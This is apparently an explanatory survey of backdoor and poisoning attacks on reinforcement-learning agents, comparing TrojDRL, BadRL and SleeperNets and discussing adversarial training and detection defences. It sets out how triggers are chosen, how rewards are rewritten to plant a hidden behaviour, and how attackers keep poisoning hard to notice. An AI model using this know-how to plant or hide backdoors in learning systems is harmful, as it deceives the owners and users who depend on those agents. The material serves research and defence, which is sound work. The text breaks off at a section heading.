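# Backdoor and poisoning attacks on single-agent and multi-agent learners, and adversarial training as a baseline defence

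## Learning agents, poisoning, backdoors and adversarial training

Reinforcement learning trains software by trial and error. A program, called the agent, acts in an environment, receives a numerical score after each action, and adjusts its behaviour to score higher in future. Engineers have applied it to video games, robots, stock trading, traffic control and self-driving cars, and use it to fine-tune language models.

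Poisoning attacks change the experience an agent trains on in order to change what it learns. Some make the agent generally bad at its task. Others plant a backdoor, which is bad behaviour that appears only when a particular pattern, called the trigger, is present.

Adversarial training was originally a defence against inputs that an attacker manipulates after training. Developers generate attacks against their own model and train it on them. It is unclear whether this helps against poisoning, because poisoning corrupts the training that the defence relies on.

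### One agent and its task

The standard model of one agent's task is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It has a set of states $S$, a set of actions $A$, transition probabilities $P(s' \mid s, a)$ of reaching state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$, a reward function $r(s,a)$, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state depends only on the current state and action.

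A policy $\pi$ is the rule by which the agent chooses: $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the probability that it takes action $a$ in state $s$. In deep reinforcement learning a neural network computes this probability. The agent's goal is a high discounted return, the sum of all future rewards with distant ones counting for less:

$$G_t = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k r_{t+k}$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward 100 steps away counts about 37% as much as an immediate reward. The value function $V^\pi(s)$ is the average return for an agent that starts in $s$ and follows $\pi$. Similarly, $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the average return if the agent first takes action $a$ in $s$ and follows $\pi$ from then on. Because value includes future rewards, an attacker who changes the reward in one state also changes the value of every state that leads there.

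Many agents receive only an observation of the true state, such as a camera image, which an attacker can alter without changing the state itself.

### Several agents in one environment

The standard model for several agents is the Markov game. Lloyd Shapley introduced it in 1953 as the "stochastic game", and Michael Littman brought it into reinforcement learning in 1994. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines it with $N$ agents, each with its own action set and reward $r_i$, and a transition function $P(s' \mid s, a_1, \dots, a_N)$ that depends on all the agents' simultaneous actions.

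The rewards determine the type of game. In a cooperative or team game, every agent receives the same reward, $r_1 = r_2 = \dots = r_N$. In a competitive game, which *Deep Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2021) models as zero-sum, one side's gain is the other side's loss. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2019) uses the term "general-sum" for everything in between, including two rival teams whose members cooperate with each other. Team members often see only part of the state, which is usually modelled as a decentralised partially observable MDP (Dec-POMDP), where each agent acts on its own local observation but the team must still coordinate.

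Wang, Javed and colleagues (2021) point out in *BACKDOORL* that if one player's policy in a two-player game is fixed, the game becomes an ordinary MDP for the other player, with the fixed player's behaviour absorbed into the transition probabilities and rewards. Other agents are therefore part of a learner's environment, and an attacker who controls one of them can change what the victim sees just by moving, without tampering with the victim's sensors.

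### Attacks during training and after it

*Security of Deep Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Demontis, Gupta and colleagues, 2022), a survey whose current version covers 86 studies, classifies attacks by when the attacker can act. A training-time attacker can modify what the agent learns, while a test-time attacker targets an agent that has finished learning, and might add faint noise to its camera images or steer another agent so that the victim fails. An opponent trained to use only its own behaviour to make a fixed victim fail is called an adversarial policy.

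The MPI-SWS conference tutorial *Adversarial Sequential Decision Making* (2022) describes training-time attacks as tampering with the learning loop. The attacker may replace the agent's action $a_t$ with $a_t^\dagger$ before it reaches the environment, and may alter the reward and next state the agent perceives to $r_t^\dagger$ and $s_{t+1}^\dagger$. The agent runs an ordinary learning algorithm on this false experience.

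Poisoning a learning agent is less direct than poisoning a supervised model, which learns from labelled examples, so an attacker can rewrite the labels. The same attack works on an agent that copies recorded behaviour, since the recorded actions serve as labels. Most reinforcement learners have no labels, so the attacker has to make the behaviour they want appear to earn more reward.

The table lists where an attacker can intervene, with a self-driving car as the example throughout. The reward and observation examples follow Demontis and colleagues.

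| What the attacker alters | Example |
| --- | --- |
| Reward | The simulator pays the car for keeping left in a country that drives on the right. |
| Observation | Some stop signs in the training images carry a yellow sticker. |
| Action | The car chooses to brake, a tampered controller accelerates, and the car learns that braking ends badly. |
| Transition | Someone oils the practice track, so that a normal turn of the wheel ends in a skid. |
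| Stored dataset | Someone edits the log of past journeys that the car learns from. |
| Finished model | The manufacturer downloads a ready-made driving policy from a developer who hid a fault in it. |

The damage an edited record can do depends on the learning method. On-policy methods such as PPO (proximal policy optimization) train on what the current policy has just done. Off-policy methods such as DQN (deep Q-network) keep old experience and reuse it, so one altered record can affect many later updates. Offline methods train only on recorded data.

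A threat model specifies which of these channels the attacker controls, how much the attacker may change, and what the attacker knows. Knowledge ranges from white-box (everything, including the network's weights) to black-box (only inputs and outputs). Published attacks differ widely on all three. In Wang and colleagues' threat model, the attacker is the developer who trains the policy and can do anything during training. The user who receives the policy can spot suspicious program code but cannot find a backdoor by inspecting the network's weights. *SleeperNets* (Rathbun, Amato and Oprea, 2024) assumes an intruder on the machine where the victim trains its own agent. The intruder can alter only observations and rewards, and only within a budget $\beta$, called the poisoning rate, which is the share of training observations that the attack may poison.

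MPI-SWS distinguishes two variants of untriggered poisoning. In a targeted attack, the attacker wants the agent to learn a specific policy $\pi^\dagger$, while in an untargeted attack the aim is only to make the agent perform badly. The crudest way to do the latter is to flip the sign of every reward, so that the agent seeks what its designers wanted it to avoid. Demontis and colleagues class both variants as attacks on availability, because the owner no longer has a working agent. They class backdoors as attacks on integrity, because the agent still works but occasionally does something its owner never intended.

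Their survey also has a category for poisoning that spoils the agent's behaviour only in certain states, such as at roundabouts. This is much like a backdoor, except that the roundabout acts as the trigger, so the attacker doesn't have to add one.

### The two aims of a backdoor attacker

A backdoor attack has a poisoning phase during training and a triggering phase after deployment. MPI-SWS gives an idealised description of the policy the attacker wants. This policy agrees with the optimal policy in every state that normal operation reaches, and has very low value in the trigger states, which normal operation never reaches. For example, a backdoored car might accelerate hard whenever a certain sticker is in view. Under this description, ordinary testing cannot find the backdoor, because a test drive without the sticker visits only states where the clean and backdoored policies behave identically.

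Real attacks only approximate this ideal, so researchers measure how close they get. Rathbun and colleagues write the attacker's aims as two optimisation problems. Let $\tau(s)$ be state $s$ with the trigger added, $a^+$ the action that the attacker wants, $\pi^+$ the poisoned policy and $\pi$ a policy trained without poisoning. The attacker wants to

$$\text{maximise } \mathbb{E}_s\left[\pi^+(a^+ \mid \tau(s))\right] \quad \text{and} \quad \text{minimise } \mathbb{E}_s\left[\,\left|V^{\pi^+}(s) - V^{\pi}(s)\right|\,\right],$$

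with both values computed in the clean MDP. In words: the agent should take the chosen action whenever the trigger is present, and should otherwise be worth as much as a clean agent.

The attack success rate measures the first aim. It is the probability that the agent picks $a^+$ over the observations of a normal episode, with the trigger added to each one. The benign return ratio measures the second. It is the poisoned agent's return divided by that of an unpoisoned agent, capped at 100%. Both numbers are needed to judge an attack. One attack in the comparison kept the full return on a highway-merging task but had a success rate of 0.2%, so it had planted almost no backdoor. Another reached 73% success on a car-racing task but left the agent with about 27% of its normal return, which any developer who looked at the training curve would have noticed.

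The success rate counts actions rather than harm, though the same wrong action may be fatal on a motorway and harmless in an empty car park. It also needs adapting for continuous actions such as steering angles. *UNIDOOR* (2025) defines success for discrete actions as the target action having the highest probability. For continuous actions it can only require the output to be as close as possible to the target, so any percentage depends on what counts as close enough. Wang and colleagues, whose backdoor triggers a whole sequence of losing actions, instead report how often the victim wins with and without the trigger. These figures measure different things and cannot be compared directly.

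### Adversarial training as a min-max problem

The formula for adversarial training comes from work on image classifiers. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write it as

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[\max_{\delta \in \Delta} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\right]$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the network's weights, $x$ for an image, $y$ for its correct label and $D$ for the source of the data. The loss $L$ is a number that is high when the network gets the label wrong. The change to the image is $\delta$, and $\Delta$ is the set of changes the attacker may make, such as all those that shift each pixel by at most some small amount.

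The inner maximum in the formula represents the attacker's problem, which is to find the permitted change to a given image that most increases the network's loss. The trainer solves the outer minimum by finding weights that keep this worst-case loss low on average over the data. Training alternates between the two. For each batch of images, the trainer starts from a point inside the permitted region and uses projected gradient descent, which repeats two steps several times: change the pixels slightly in the direction that raises the loss, then move the image back into the region if it has left. The trainer then updates the weights on the altered images, with their original labels.

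Mądry and colleagues trained networks this way on two standard image collections, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR10 (small photographs of ten kinds of object). Against the strongest attacks they tried, their best networks kept more than 89% accuracy on MNIST and 46% on CIFAR10. They also found that robust networks need considerably more capacity than ordinary ones.

If the loss is low for every change in $\Delta$, no attack inside $\Delta$ can fool the network on that data. In practice nobody solves the inner problem exactly, so the case for the method rests on experiments in which many searches from different starting points all ended at similar loss values. This suggests that much worse attacks are hard to find by following gradients.

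Adversarial training does not cover changes outside the allowed set $\Delta$, and its formula assumes that nobody has tampered with the training data $D$ or the labels $y$. The maximum models an attacker who alters inputs after they are drawn from $D$, whereas a poisoner alters $D$ itself. A sticker also falls outside $\Delta$ if $\Delta$ allows only a small change to each pixel, because a sticker changes a few pixels by a large amount. A trainer could enlarge $\Delta$ to include sticker-like patches, but would first need some idea of what the trigger looks like.

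### Three activities with one name

Papers on learning agents use "adversarial training" for three different activities, so the phrase alone doesn't show that anyone tested a defence.

Adversarial training on perturbed inputs uses almost the same formula for agents as for image classifiers, but perturbs the agent's observation instead of an image. *Falsification-Based Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (2020) cites versions that perturb only camera images and versions that perturb the entire state vector.

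Training against an adversarial opponent replaces the small change $\delta$ with a second learner. Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, train a "protagonist" that controls a simulated robot alongside an "adversary" that pushes the robot's body to make it fail. The two play a zero-sum Markov game, and each learns in turn while the other holds still. If $\mu$ is the protagonist's policy, $\nu$ the adversary's and $R$ the protagonist's expected return, the aim is

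$$\max_\mu \min_\nu R(\mu, \nu)$$

*Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization* (2026) still states the problem in this max–min form. The operators are in the opposite order from the classifier formula only because agents maximise reward while classifiers minimise loss. The limit on the adversary's strength corresponds to $\Delta$.

The third activity is training an attacking policy, which does not make any model more robust. Wang and colleagues use "adversarial training" for the step in which they train a policy to lose quickly, which they then use to build their backdoor.

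### How surveys divide the field

Demontis and colleagues label each attack and defence as single-agent or multi-agent. Five of the eight earlier surveys they compare with their own also cover both settings. They count only reinforcement learners as agents and treat pedestrians and human drivers as part of the environment, so a road with many people and one learning car is a single-agent problem.

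Most of the attack literature concerns single-agent learners. A count of the 54 entries in the table of attacks (some papers have more than one) gives 11 that are multi-agent and one that covers both settings. Seventeen entries are training-time attacks, of which four are multi-agent. Three of those four plant backdoors, and the fourth forces a chosen policy on a series of learners that train independently, a setting that doesn't closely resemble either a team or a contest.

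The survey classifies Wang and colleagues' attack under multi-agent learning and their attempted defence under single-agent learning, because an opponent must trigger the attack, while the defence cleans up a single policy. It classifies Pinto and colleagues' method under game theory, although it describes game-theoretic defences as a form of adversarial training.

Adversarial training is the most common technique in the survey's table of defences. It appears, alone or in combination, in 18 of 37 entries, or 21 if game-theoretic methods are included. But only one of those entries addresses poisoned training data, specifically poisoned rewards. All five multi-agent defences address test-time attacks. The table's only backdoor defence cleans up the policy after training and doesn't use adversarial training.

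## A trigger in one agent's observations: TrojDRL, BadRL and SleeperNets

The simplest backdoor in a learning agent links one pattern to one action. During training, the attacker adds the pattern to a few of the agent's observations and gives a high reward for the chosen action whenever the pattern is present. TrojDRL, BadRL and SleeperNets all work this way, but they differ in which steps are poisoned and how the reward is set. The choice of reward matters a great deal outside simple video games.

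### TrojDRL: a patch of pixels and a fixed bonus

Kiourti, Wardega and colleagues (2019), in *TrojDRL*, presented what they believed to be the first backdoor attack on deep reinforcement learners. Their victims learned to play Atari video games from the screen image, and the trigger was a 3×3 patch of pixels in the top left corner. At regular intervals during training, the attacker stamps the patch on the agent's observation and replaces the game's reward with

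$$r^\dagger = \begin{cases} +1 & \text{if } a = a^+ \\ -1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $a^+$ is the target action, as before.

The penalty matters as much as the bonus because the victims were actor-critic learners, which train a second network to estimate the value of each state. They reinforce an action according to its advantage, $A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$, which is how much better the action is than the agent's average behaviour in that state. If the attacker gave a reward of +1 for every action taken when the patch was present, the triggered states would have a higher estimated value, but no action in them would have an advantage. Rewarding one action and penalising the rest gives the target action an advantage over the others.

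Kiourti and colleagues considered two attackers. The strong attacker is a contractor hired by the victim to train the agent, and can override the agent's actions. On half of the poisoned steps it forces the target action, and on the other half it forces some other action, so the agent gets many examples of both. The weak attacker only supplies the environment, such as a doctored simulator. It can change the agent's observations and rewards, but has to wait for the agent to try the target action on its own. Both attackers keep the altered rewards within the normal range of −1 to 1, so that no single reward looks odd.

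TrojDRL tests the attack on six games: Breakout, Pong, Qbert, Space Invaders, Seaquest and Crazy Climber. Poisoning 20,000 of 80 million training states (0.025%) was enough for targeted attacks. The backdoored agents took the target action 99–100% of the time when the patch was present and scored about as well as clean agents when it wasn't.

For Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle, TrojDRL also measured how long the patch had to stay on screen before the agent lost a life. The average was 24 states for the strong attacker's agent and 26 for the weak attacker's, compared with 723 for a clean agent shown the same patch. About 20 states pass between one hit of the ball and the next, so the backdoored agents usually missed the ball the first or second time it came down. The small gap between the two attackers suggests that overriding actions adds little in Breakout at this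 poisoning rate.

In an untargeted version of the attack, the attacker forces a random action at each poisoned step and always sets the reward to +1. The agent learns to act at random when it sees the patch. This was as destructive as the targeted version in Breakout (20 states to failure) but required more poisoning. For Crazy Climber, the attacker had to poison 80,000 states.

### BadRL: poisoning only where it hurts

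A TrojDRL attacker spreads the poison evenly, so much of it lands on states where a wrong move costs nothing. Cui, Han and colleagues (2023), in *BadRL*, give the opening state of a Breakout game as an example. They rank states by an "attack value",

$$V_A(s) = Q^*(s, \pi^*(s)) - Q^*(s, a^+)$$

where $\pi^*$ is the optimal policy in the clean task and $Q^*$ gives its action values. This is the future reward that an agent would lose by taking the target action once and playing perfectly afterwards. The attacker poisons a step only if its attack value is in the top $k$% of those seen so far, and stops when the budget runs out. After deployment, the attacker again saves the trigger for states with a high attack value.

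The bonus is still fixed, but it is now set to the smallest positive reward in each game. BadRL also uses an optimiser to design the trigger, instead of having the attacker pick a patch by hand. The optimiser adjusts the pattern until the weight updates from triggered states resemble those from clean states. (Formally, it maximises the mutual information between the two sets of gradients.) This is meant to make ordinary training help preserve the backdoor, when it might otherwise make the network forget it.

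BadRL requires more access than TrojDRL. To estimate $Q^*$, the attacker needs a simulator of the clean task and unlimited time on it. Cui and colleagues consider this realistic, since someone planning to attack a self-driving car could collect data by driving their own car in similar areas. Rathbun and colleagues object that a company training on a proprietary environment is unlikely to share it, and that tuning the trigger also requires gradients from the victim's network. The second objection seems right, and it is at odds with Cui and colleagues' description of their attack as black-box, by which they mean only that the attacker doesn't know the learning algorithm or the exact MDP.

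In return, the attacker needs to poison very few training steps. Cui and colleagues poisoned 0.002–0.003% of them on four Atari games, and the agents took the target action every time they saw the trigger. In Breakout, showing the trigger in 0.47% of states cut the agent's score by 85%. TrojDRL's success rate was only 27% in Breakout, 35% in Qbert and 16% in Space Invaders, but 99% in Pong.

However, Cui and colleagues ran TrojDRL at BadRL's poisoning rate, roughly a tenth of the rate Kiourti and colleagues had used. The experiment therefore shows that BadRL needs less poisoning, but it doesn't contradict the 99–100% success rates in the original TrojDRL work. The averages are fairly solid by the standards of this literature, with five random seeds and 30 episodes for each.

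The tuning method also mattered. A variant of BadRL that tuned the trigger as if the policy were a finished classifier, by searching for noise that would confuse it, had a 0.4% success rate in Breakout. Cui and colleagues explain that the policy keeps changing during training, so a trigger fitted to the current network soon becomes outdated. This explanation is incomplete, because the same variant reached 100% in Pong and Qbert.

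### Two tasks that defeat a fixed bonus

Cui and colleagues prove that a successful attack exists if the trigger never occurs naturally and each targeted state has a single best action. The attacker can then alter the MDP so that its optimal policy takes the target action when the trigger is present and acts normally otherwise. But the proof doesn't show that a fixed bonus is the right alteration.

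Rathbun and colleagues prove that for any bonus $c$ and poisoning rate $\beta$ the attacker fixes in advance, there is a task on which giving a reward of $+c$ for the target action and $-c$ for any other action fails. Their proof uses two small MDPs, $M_1$ and $M_2$.

In $M_1$, the agent sees the trigger in a state called Start. The target action earns $+c$ and nothing afterwards. The alternative, $a_1$, costs $c$ but leads to a state called Survive, where the agent collects $+c$ on every later step. With $c = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, the two actions are worth

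$$Q(\tau(\text{Start}), a^+) = 1$$

$$Q(\tau(\text{Start}), a_1) = -1 + 0.9 + 0.9^2 + \dots = -1 + \frac{0.9}{1 - 0.9} = 8$$

The agent therefore learns to accept the penalty and avoid the target action. Since $c$ multiplies both values, the same construction works against a bonus of any size.

The discount factor decides the outcome. At $\gamma = 0.5$ the alternative is worth $-1 + 1 = 0$ and the target action wins, while at $\gamma = 0.99$ the alternative is worth 98. The crossover is at $\gamma = 2/3$. (Rathbun and colleagues put it at 1/2, because their sum leaves the first reward in Survive undiscounted, but this makes no difference to the argument.)

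$M_1$ is a simplified version of any task where the target action ends the episode early. For example, a car earns its bonus only once if it swerves into a barrier, but it keeps earning reward for the rest of the journey if it ignores the trigger.

$M_2$ is about damage to normal behaviour. The agent can reach the finish by a fast route with one intermediate state or by a slow route with two. Finishing pays $c$, so a clean agent takes the fast route. During poisoned training, each intermediate state carries the trigger with probability $\beta$, in which case the agent takes the target action and collects $c$. The slow route has one more state where this can happen. With $c = 1$, $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\beta = 0.2$:

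$$\text{fast: } 0.9 \times 0.2 + 0.9^2 = 0.99$$

$$\text{slow: } 0.9 \times 0.2 + 0.9^2 \times 0.2 + 0.9^3 \approx 1.07$$

Without poisoning, the routes are worth 0.81 and 0.73. The bonuses reverse the order of the routes, so the agent takes the slow route even when the trigger is absent, and its owner may notice.

The slow route is better whenever $\gamma > 1 - \beta$. At $\gamma = 0.99$ this requires a poisoning rate above 1%, far more than TrojDRL's 0.025%, so $M_2$ looks like a weaker objection in practice than $M_1$. However, a bonus larger than the finishing reward lowers the required rate, and an attacker who runs into the problem in $M_1$ will be tempted to raise the bonus.

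*UNIDOOR* makes a similar case from experiments that vary TrojDRL's bonus and the task. A bonus chosen by hand for one task doesn't carry over to others, because genuine rewards differ between tasks and the agent's behaviour keeps changing as it trains.

### SleeperNets: cancelling the future

Rathbun and colleagues' remedy is to set the reward so that nothing after the triggered step counts. Suppose that the agent takes action $a$ in a triggered state $s_p$ and moves to $s'$. The attacker replaces the reward with

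$$r^\dagger = \mathbb{1}[a = a^+] - \gamma V(s')$$

Here $\mathbb{1}[a = a^+]$ is 1 if the agent took the target action and 0 otherwise, and $V(s')$ is the value of the next state under the agent's current policy $\pi$ in the poisoned task. The value of any state is the average immediate reward plus $\gamma$ times the value of the next state, so for a triggered state

$$V(s_p) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s_p) \sum_{s'} P'(s' \mid s_p, a) \left( \mathbb{1}[a = a^+] - \gamma V(s') + \gamma V(s') \right)$$

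where $P'$ gives the transition probabilities of the poisoned task. The two $\gamma V(s')$ terms cancel. What remains in the brackets doesn't depend on $s'$, and the probabilities $P'$ sum to 1, so

$$V(s_p) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s_p)\, \mathbb{1}[a = a^+] = \pi(a^+ \mid s_p)$$

The value of a triggered state equals the probability that the agent takes the target action there (their Lemma 1), so the agent can raise that value only by taking the target action more often. In $M_1$, the target action is now worth 1 and the alternative 0, whatever the discount factor.

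Fixing $M_2$ requires another correction, this time to the step before the trigger. When the agent moves from a clean state into a triggered state $s_p = \tau(s')$, the attacker changes the genuine reward $r$ to

$$r - \gamma V(s_p) + \gamma V(s')$$

When the learner adds $\gamma V(s_p)$ for the next state, the result is $r + \gamma V(s')$, the same as without the trigger. The agent therefore no longer gains by staying where triggers appear. This gives Lemma 2, which states that in clean states every policy has the same value in the poisoned task as in the original.

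A policy is optimal in the triggered states if and only if it takes the target action there with probability 1 (Theorem 1). It is optimal in the clean states of the poisoned task if and only if it is optimal in the original task (Theorem 2). An agent that learns an optimal policy for the poisoned task therefore always takes the target action when the trigger is present and acts optimally for the original task when it is absent.

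The proofs assume that the trigger never occurs in the clean task and that each triggered state corresponds to exactly one clean state. Rathbun and colleagues argue that neither assumption matters much in practice, and that the trigger can occur naturally as long as it does so rarely. A more serious gap is that the theorems describe the optimal policy, which a neural network may never reach. They also require the attacker to know $V$ exactly.

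The attacker can't look up $V$, and this is why timing matters. TrojDRL and BadRL attackers work during the episode. They see the current state and must decide at once whether to add the trigger and what to pay, before anyone knows how the episode will turn out. A SleeperNets attacker waits until the episode is over and then edits the record:

1. Pick a random fraction $\beta$ of the steps and add the trigger to their observations.
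2. Estimate the value of the states around each chosen step from the rewards that actually followed.
3. Use these estimates to rewrite the reward at the chosen step and the one before it.
4. Pass the altered record to the learning algorithm.

The agent acted on clean observations throughout that episode, so there was no strange behaviour for anyone watching it to notice.

In the practical version, the reward at a triggered step is $\pm c - \alpha \gamma \hat{V}(s')$, where $\hat{V}(s')$ is the estimated value of the next state and $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the future to subtract. Suppose $c = 1$, $\alpha = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, and the episode earns a discounted total of 10 from the next state. The attacker then sets the reward to $1 - 9 = -8$ if the agent took the target action and $-1 - 9 = -10$ if it didn't. Both rewards are negative, but when the learner adds back the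 9 for future rewards, they become $+1$ and $-1$.

Rathbun and colleagues claim that editing after the episode takes no more access than editing during it. This is true for an intruder on the training machine, but not for Kiourti and colleagues' weak attacker, who only supplies the environment and can't change a reward once the environment has returned it.

### The comparison on six tasks

Rathbun and colleagues tested the three attacks on two Atari games, a car-racing game, a highway simulator where the car has to merge left, a simulated robot car with lidar, and a bitcoin trading simulator. Every victim trained with PPO and had a discrete set of actions. In the image-based tasks, the trigger was a 6×6 checkerboard. For the robot car, it was a lidar reading of four vases around the car, which can't occur naturally because that world contains only one vase. For the trading agent, it was an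 extra yes/no field in the market data.

Within each task, all three attacks had the same poisoning budget. The researchers tried two values of $c$ for each attack, averaged over three random seeds, and reported the best setting. Each cell in the table gives the attack success rate followed by the benign return ratio.

| Task (target action) | Budget | SleeperNets | TrojDRL-W | BadRL-M |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
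| Breakout (move right) | 0.03% | 100% / 100% | 99.8% / 97.7% | 99.3% / 84.4% |
| Qbert (move right) | 0.03% | 100% / 100% | 98.4% / 100% | 47.2% / 100% |
| Trade BTC (bet everything on a fall) | 0.005% | 100% / 100% | 97.5% / 100% | 38.8% / 100% |
| Safety Car (accelerate) | 0.5% | 100% / 96.5% | 86.7% / 81.3% | 70.6% / 83.6% |
| Car Racing (turn right) | 0.5% | 100% / 97.0% | 73.0% / 26.6% | 44.1% / 98.1% |
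| Highway Merge (merge right) | 0.5% | 100% / 99.0% | 57.2% / 91.4% | 0.2% / 100% |

All three attacks succeed more than 99% of the time on Breakout, so their success rates on that game alone barely distinguish them. Kiourti and colleagues and Cui and colleagues had tested only Atari games, so a fixed bonus looked sufficient. Kiourti and colleagues also used rewards between −1 and 1, so a bonus of 1 was as large as any genuine reward.

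Highway Merge is much closer to $M_1$. Merging to the right at the wrong moment can cause a collision, and Rathbun and colleagues believe this is why the rival attacks did so poorly on the task. By contrast, they think TrojDRL-W reached 97.5% on bitcoin trading because the agent can undo a bad bet the next day and so risks only one day's price change.

BadRL-M failed on Highway Merge for a different reason. It poisons only states where the target action would do great harm, and that task has few of them, so the agent hardly ever saw the trigger during training. The same selectiveness had greatly reduced the amount of poisoning needed in Cui and colleagues' experiments.

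The averages are rough because they come from only three seeds. TrojDRL-W's success rate averaged 57.2% on Highway Merge, with a standard deviation of 29 percentage points, and 73.0% on Car Racing, with a standard deviation of 47 points, so the attack worked on some runs and largely failed on others. SleeperNets' success rates did not vary this widely, although its return on Safety Car varied by 25 points.

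There are two reasons not to take the margins at face value. The first is that SleeperNets was compared with weakened versions of the other attacks. TrojDRL-W uses Kiourti and colleagues' weak attacker, who can't override actions, and BadRL-M uses a hand-made trigger instead of a tuned one. Rathbun and colleagues used these versions because they wanted to compare ways of setting the reward under similar access. They also argue that overriding actions is easy to detect and has no theoretical benefit, and that anyone could add a tuned trigger to any of the three attacks. The choice is reasonable for their purpose, but it doesn't show how SleeperNets would compare with the full versions. Overriding actions made little difference in Kiourti and colleagues' Breakout test, but Cui and colleagues found that their own attack succeeded less often without it.

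The other reason is that Rathbun and colleagues tried more settings for SleeperNets. They tested three values of $\alpha$ as well as two of $c$, so its best result generally comes from six settings, while each rival's comes from two. The choice of $\alpha$ matters a lot on Car Racing, where SleeperNets' success rate was 97–100% with $\alpha = 1$ but only 22–23% with $\alpha = 0$, far below TrojDRL-W.

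The 100% on Highway Merge seems to come from runs with $\alpha = 0$. In those runs the attacker gave a flat reward of $\pm c$ at triggered steps, just as in TrojDRL, but edited the record after the episode and still corrected the preceding reward. Cancelling future value, the central idea of the proof, was therefore essential for Car Racing but apparently not for Highway Merge, the task with the most striking result. The later timing and the correction to the preceding step must account for the gap on Highway Merge.

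Rathbun and colleagues also varied the poisoning budget on Highway Merge, again with $\alpha = 0$. SleeperNets reached 95% success when it could poison 0.25% of observations, but only 1% success when the limit was 0.1%. TrojDRL-W needed a budget of 2.5% to pass 90% success, and the agent's return dropped by 11%. A larger budget isn't always better for SleeperNets, since at 5% the agent kept only 77% of its normal return.

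The actual poisoning rates were often far below the budget because the attacker stopped poisoning whenever the success rate was 100%. All three attacks used this rule, but SleeperNets benefited most because it tended to reach 100% early. Its poisoning rate fell to 0.001% on Breakout and 0.0006% on bitcoin trading.

### Large rewards and continuous actions

The main limitation Rathbun and colleagues acknowledge is that the altered rewards can grow without bound. The attacker subtracts the agent's future rewards, so the larger those are, the more extreme the altered reward becomes. If the value of the next state were 1,000 in the example above, the attacker would have to record a reward of −899 for the target action. An owner who scanned the rewards for outliers could catch this. Lowering $\alpha$ makes the changes smaller, but it can also make the attack fail, as Car Racing shows. Later attacks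 bound the altered rewards.

So far, the 100% success rates apply only to agents that choose from a list of actions. Rathbun and colleagues converted the steering and trading tasks to discrete choices. Both their proof and TrojDRL's bonus depend on checking whether the agent took exactly the target action, which almost never happens when actions are continuous. *Beware Untrusted Simulators* (2026) describes versions of TrojDRL and SleeperNets in which the penalty grows with the distance from the target action. Both struggled on three simulated robot tasks even at a poisoning rate of 1%, though these were new adaptations that someone may yet improve.

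### Defences the attackers tried

Rathbun and colleagues did not test any defences. They recommend training on isolated systems, which would be harder for an intruder to reach, and developing ways to detect attacks in progress.

Kiourti and colleagues examined three existing defences for image classifiers. Two search the training data for poisoned examples, so they can't help a victim who has outsourced the training.

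The spectral signatures method removes training examples that produce unusual activity in the network's last layer, then retrains the network. Kiourti and colleagues did not run it because they could not see how the retraining would work. Retraining the agent in the environment might expose it to more poison, and there are no labels for supervised training.

TrojDRL tested activation clustering, which takes all the inputs that lead to the same output and sorts them into two groups by the network's internal activity. If the model has a backdoor, one group should contain the triggered inputs. This failed on Breakout, partly because poisoned states made up only 0.025% of the data, too few to form a group. The agent also seemed to choose the target action for two different reasons on clean inputs, so clean states filled both groups. Even when poisoned states made up 10% of the sample, they were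 grouped with clean ones. Sorting into three groups did separate them, but a real defender would have no way of knowing to use three.

Neural Cleanse, a form of trigger reconstruction, needs only the trained model. For each possible output, it searches for a small pattern that makes the model produce that output. On a Breakout agent with a targeted backdoor, it found a pattern close to the real patch, and Kiourti and colleagues concede that a defender who looked at the pattern would arguably have caught the attack. Their abstract's claim that existing defences are "not effective" is therefore too strong. Neural Cleanse failed on the untargeted backdoor, where the patch causes random actions instead of one particular output.

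Cui and colleagues found that Neural Cleanse could not locate BadRL's tuned trigger. They also tried a sanitisation method by Bharti and colleagues, which projects each observation onto a subspace that should exclude the trigger. This method had worked against TrojDRL but did not stop BadRL. Cui and colleagues argue that the defences failed because a tuned trigger changes the observation very little and the backdoored policy behaves much like a clean one. The main text of their paper gives no figures for either test, so it is hard to judge how complete the failures were.

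None of these three papers tests adversarial training. Later researchers use the attacks to test new defences, but sometimes in modified form. *ORAN-DEFEND* (2026) proposes a defence for learning agents that manage mobile phone networks and tests it on attacks named after all three. Its version of SleeperNets shows the trigger over consecutive steps and mixes two kinds of fixed bonus, without subtracting future value. Stopping that attack would not show that the defence can stop the one Rathbun and colleagues designed.

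## Single-agent backdoors when the attacker has less access

Many training programs clip or rescale every reward before the agent learns from it, which would neutralise SleeperNets' extreme rewards even if nobody was looking for them. In *Adversarial Inception Backdoor Attacks against Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Rathbun, Oprea and Amato, who also wrote SleeperNets, tried to build a backdoor that keeps every altered reward between the lowest and highest rewards of the ordinary task.

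### Why a cap on rewards breaks the earlier attacks

Their counterexample is an MDP much like $M_1$. In the Start state, the target action $a^+$ ends the episode and earns nothing. The other action, $a$, leads to a state called Prosper, where the agent collects +1 on every step. Normal rewards run from 0 to 1, so the most an attacker can do when the trigger is present is pay 1 for $a^+$ and 0 for $a$. With $\gamma = 0.9$:

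$$Q(\tau(\text{Start}), a^+) = 1 \qquad Q(\tau(\text{Start}), a) = \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma} = 9$$

SleeperNets would cancel the 9 by recording a reward of −9 for $a$, but clipping changes the −9 to 0, so the agent still prefers $a$. TrojDRL would need a larger bonus than the cap allows. The target action has a lower value than $a$ whenever the discount factor $\gamma$ is above 1/2, and most learners use one well above that.

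Forcing the agent to take the target action $a^+$, as TrojDRL's strong attacker does, doesn't help. The agent takes $a^+$ more often, but doing so still ends the episode, so the action's value is still only 1.

In the Atari game Q*bert, where normal rewards range from 0 to 1, TrojDRL and SleeperNets produced rewards from −5 to +6 when unconstrained. Even TrojDRL's original penalty of −1 would stand out, because the game's normal rewards are never negative.

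### Giving the target action another action's outcome

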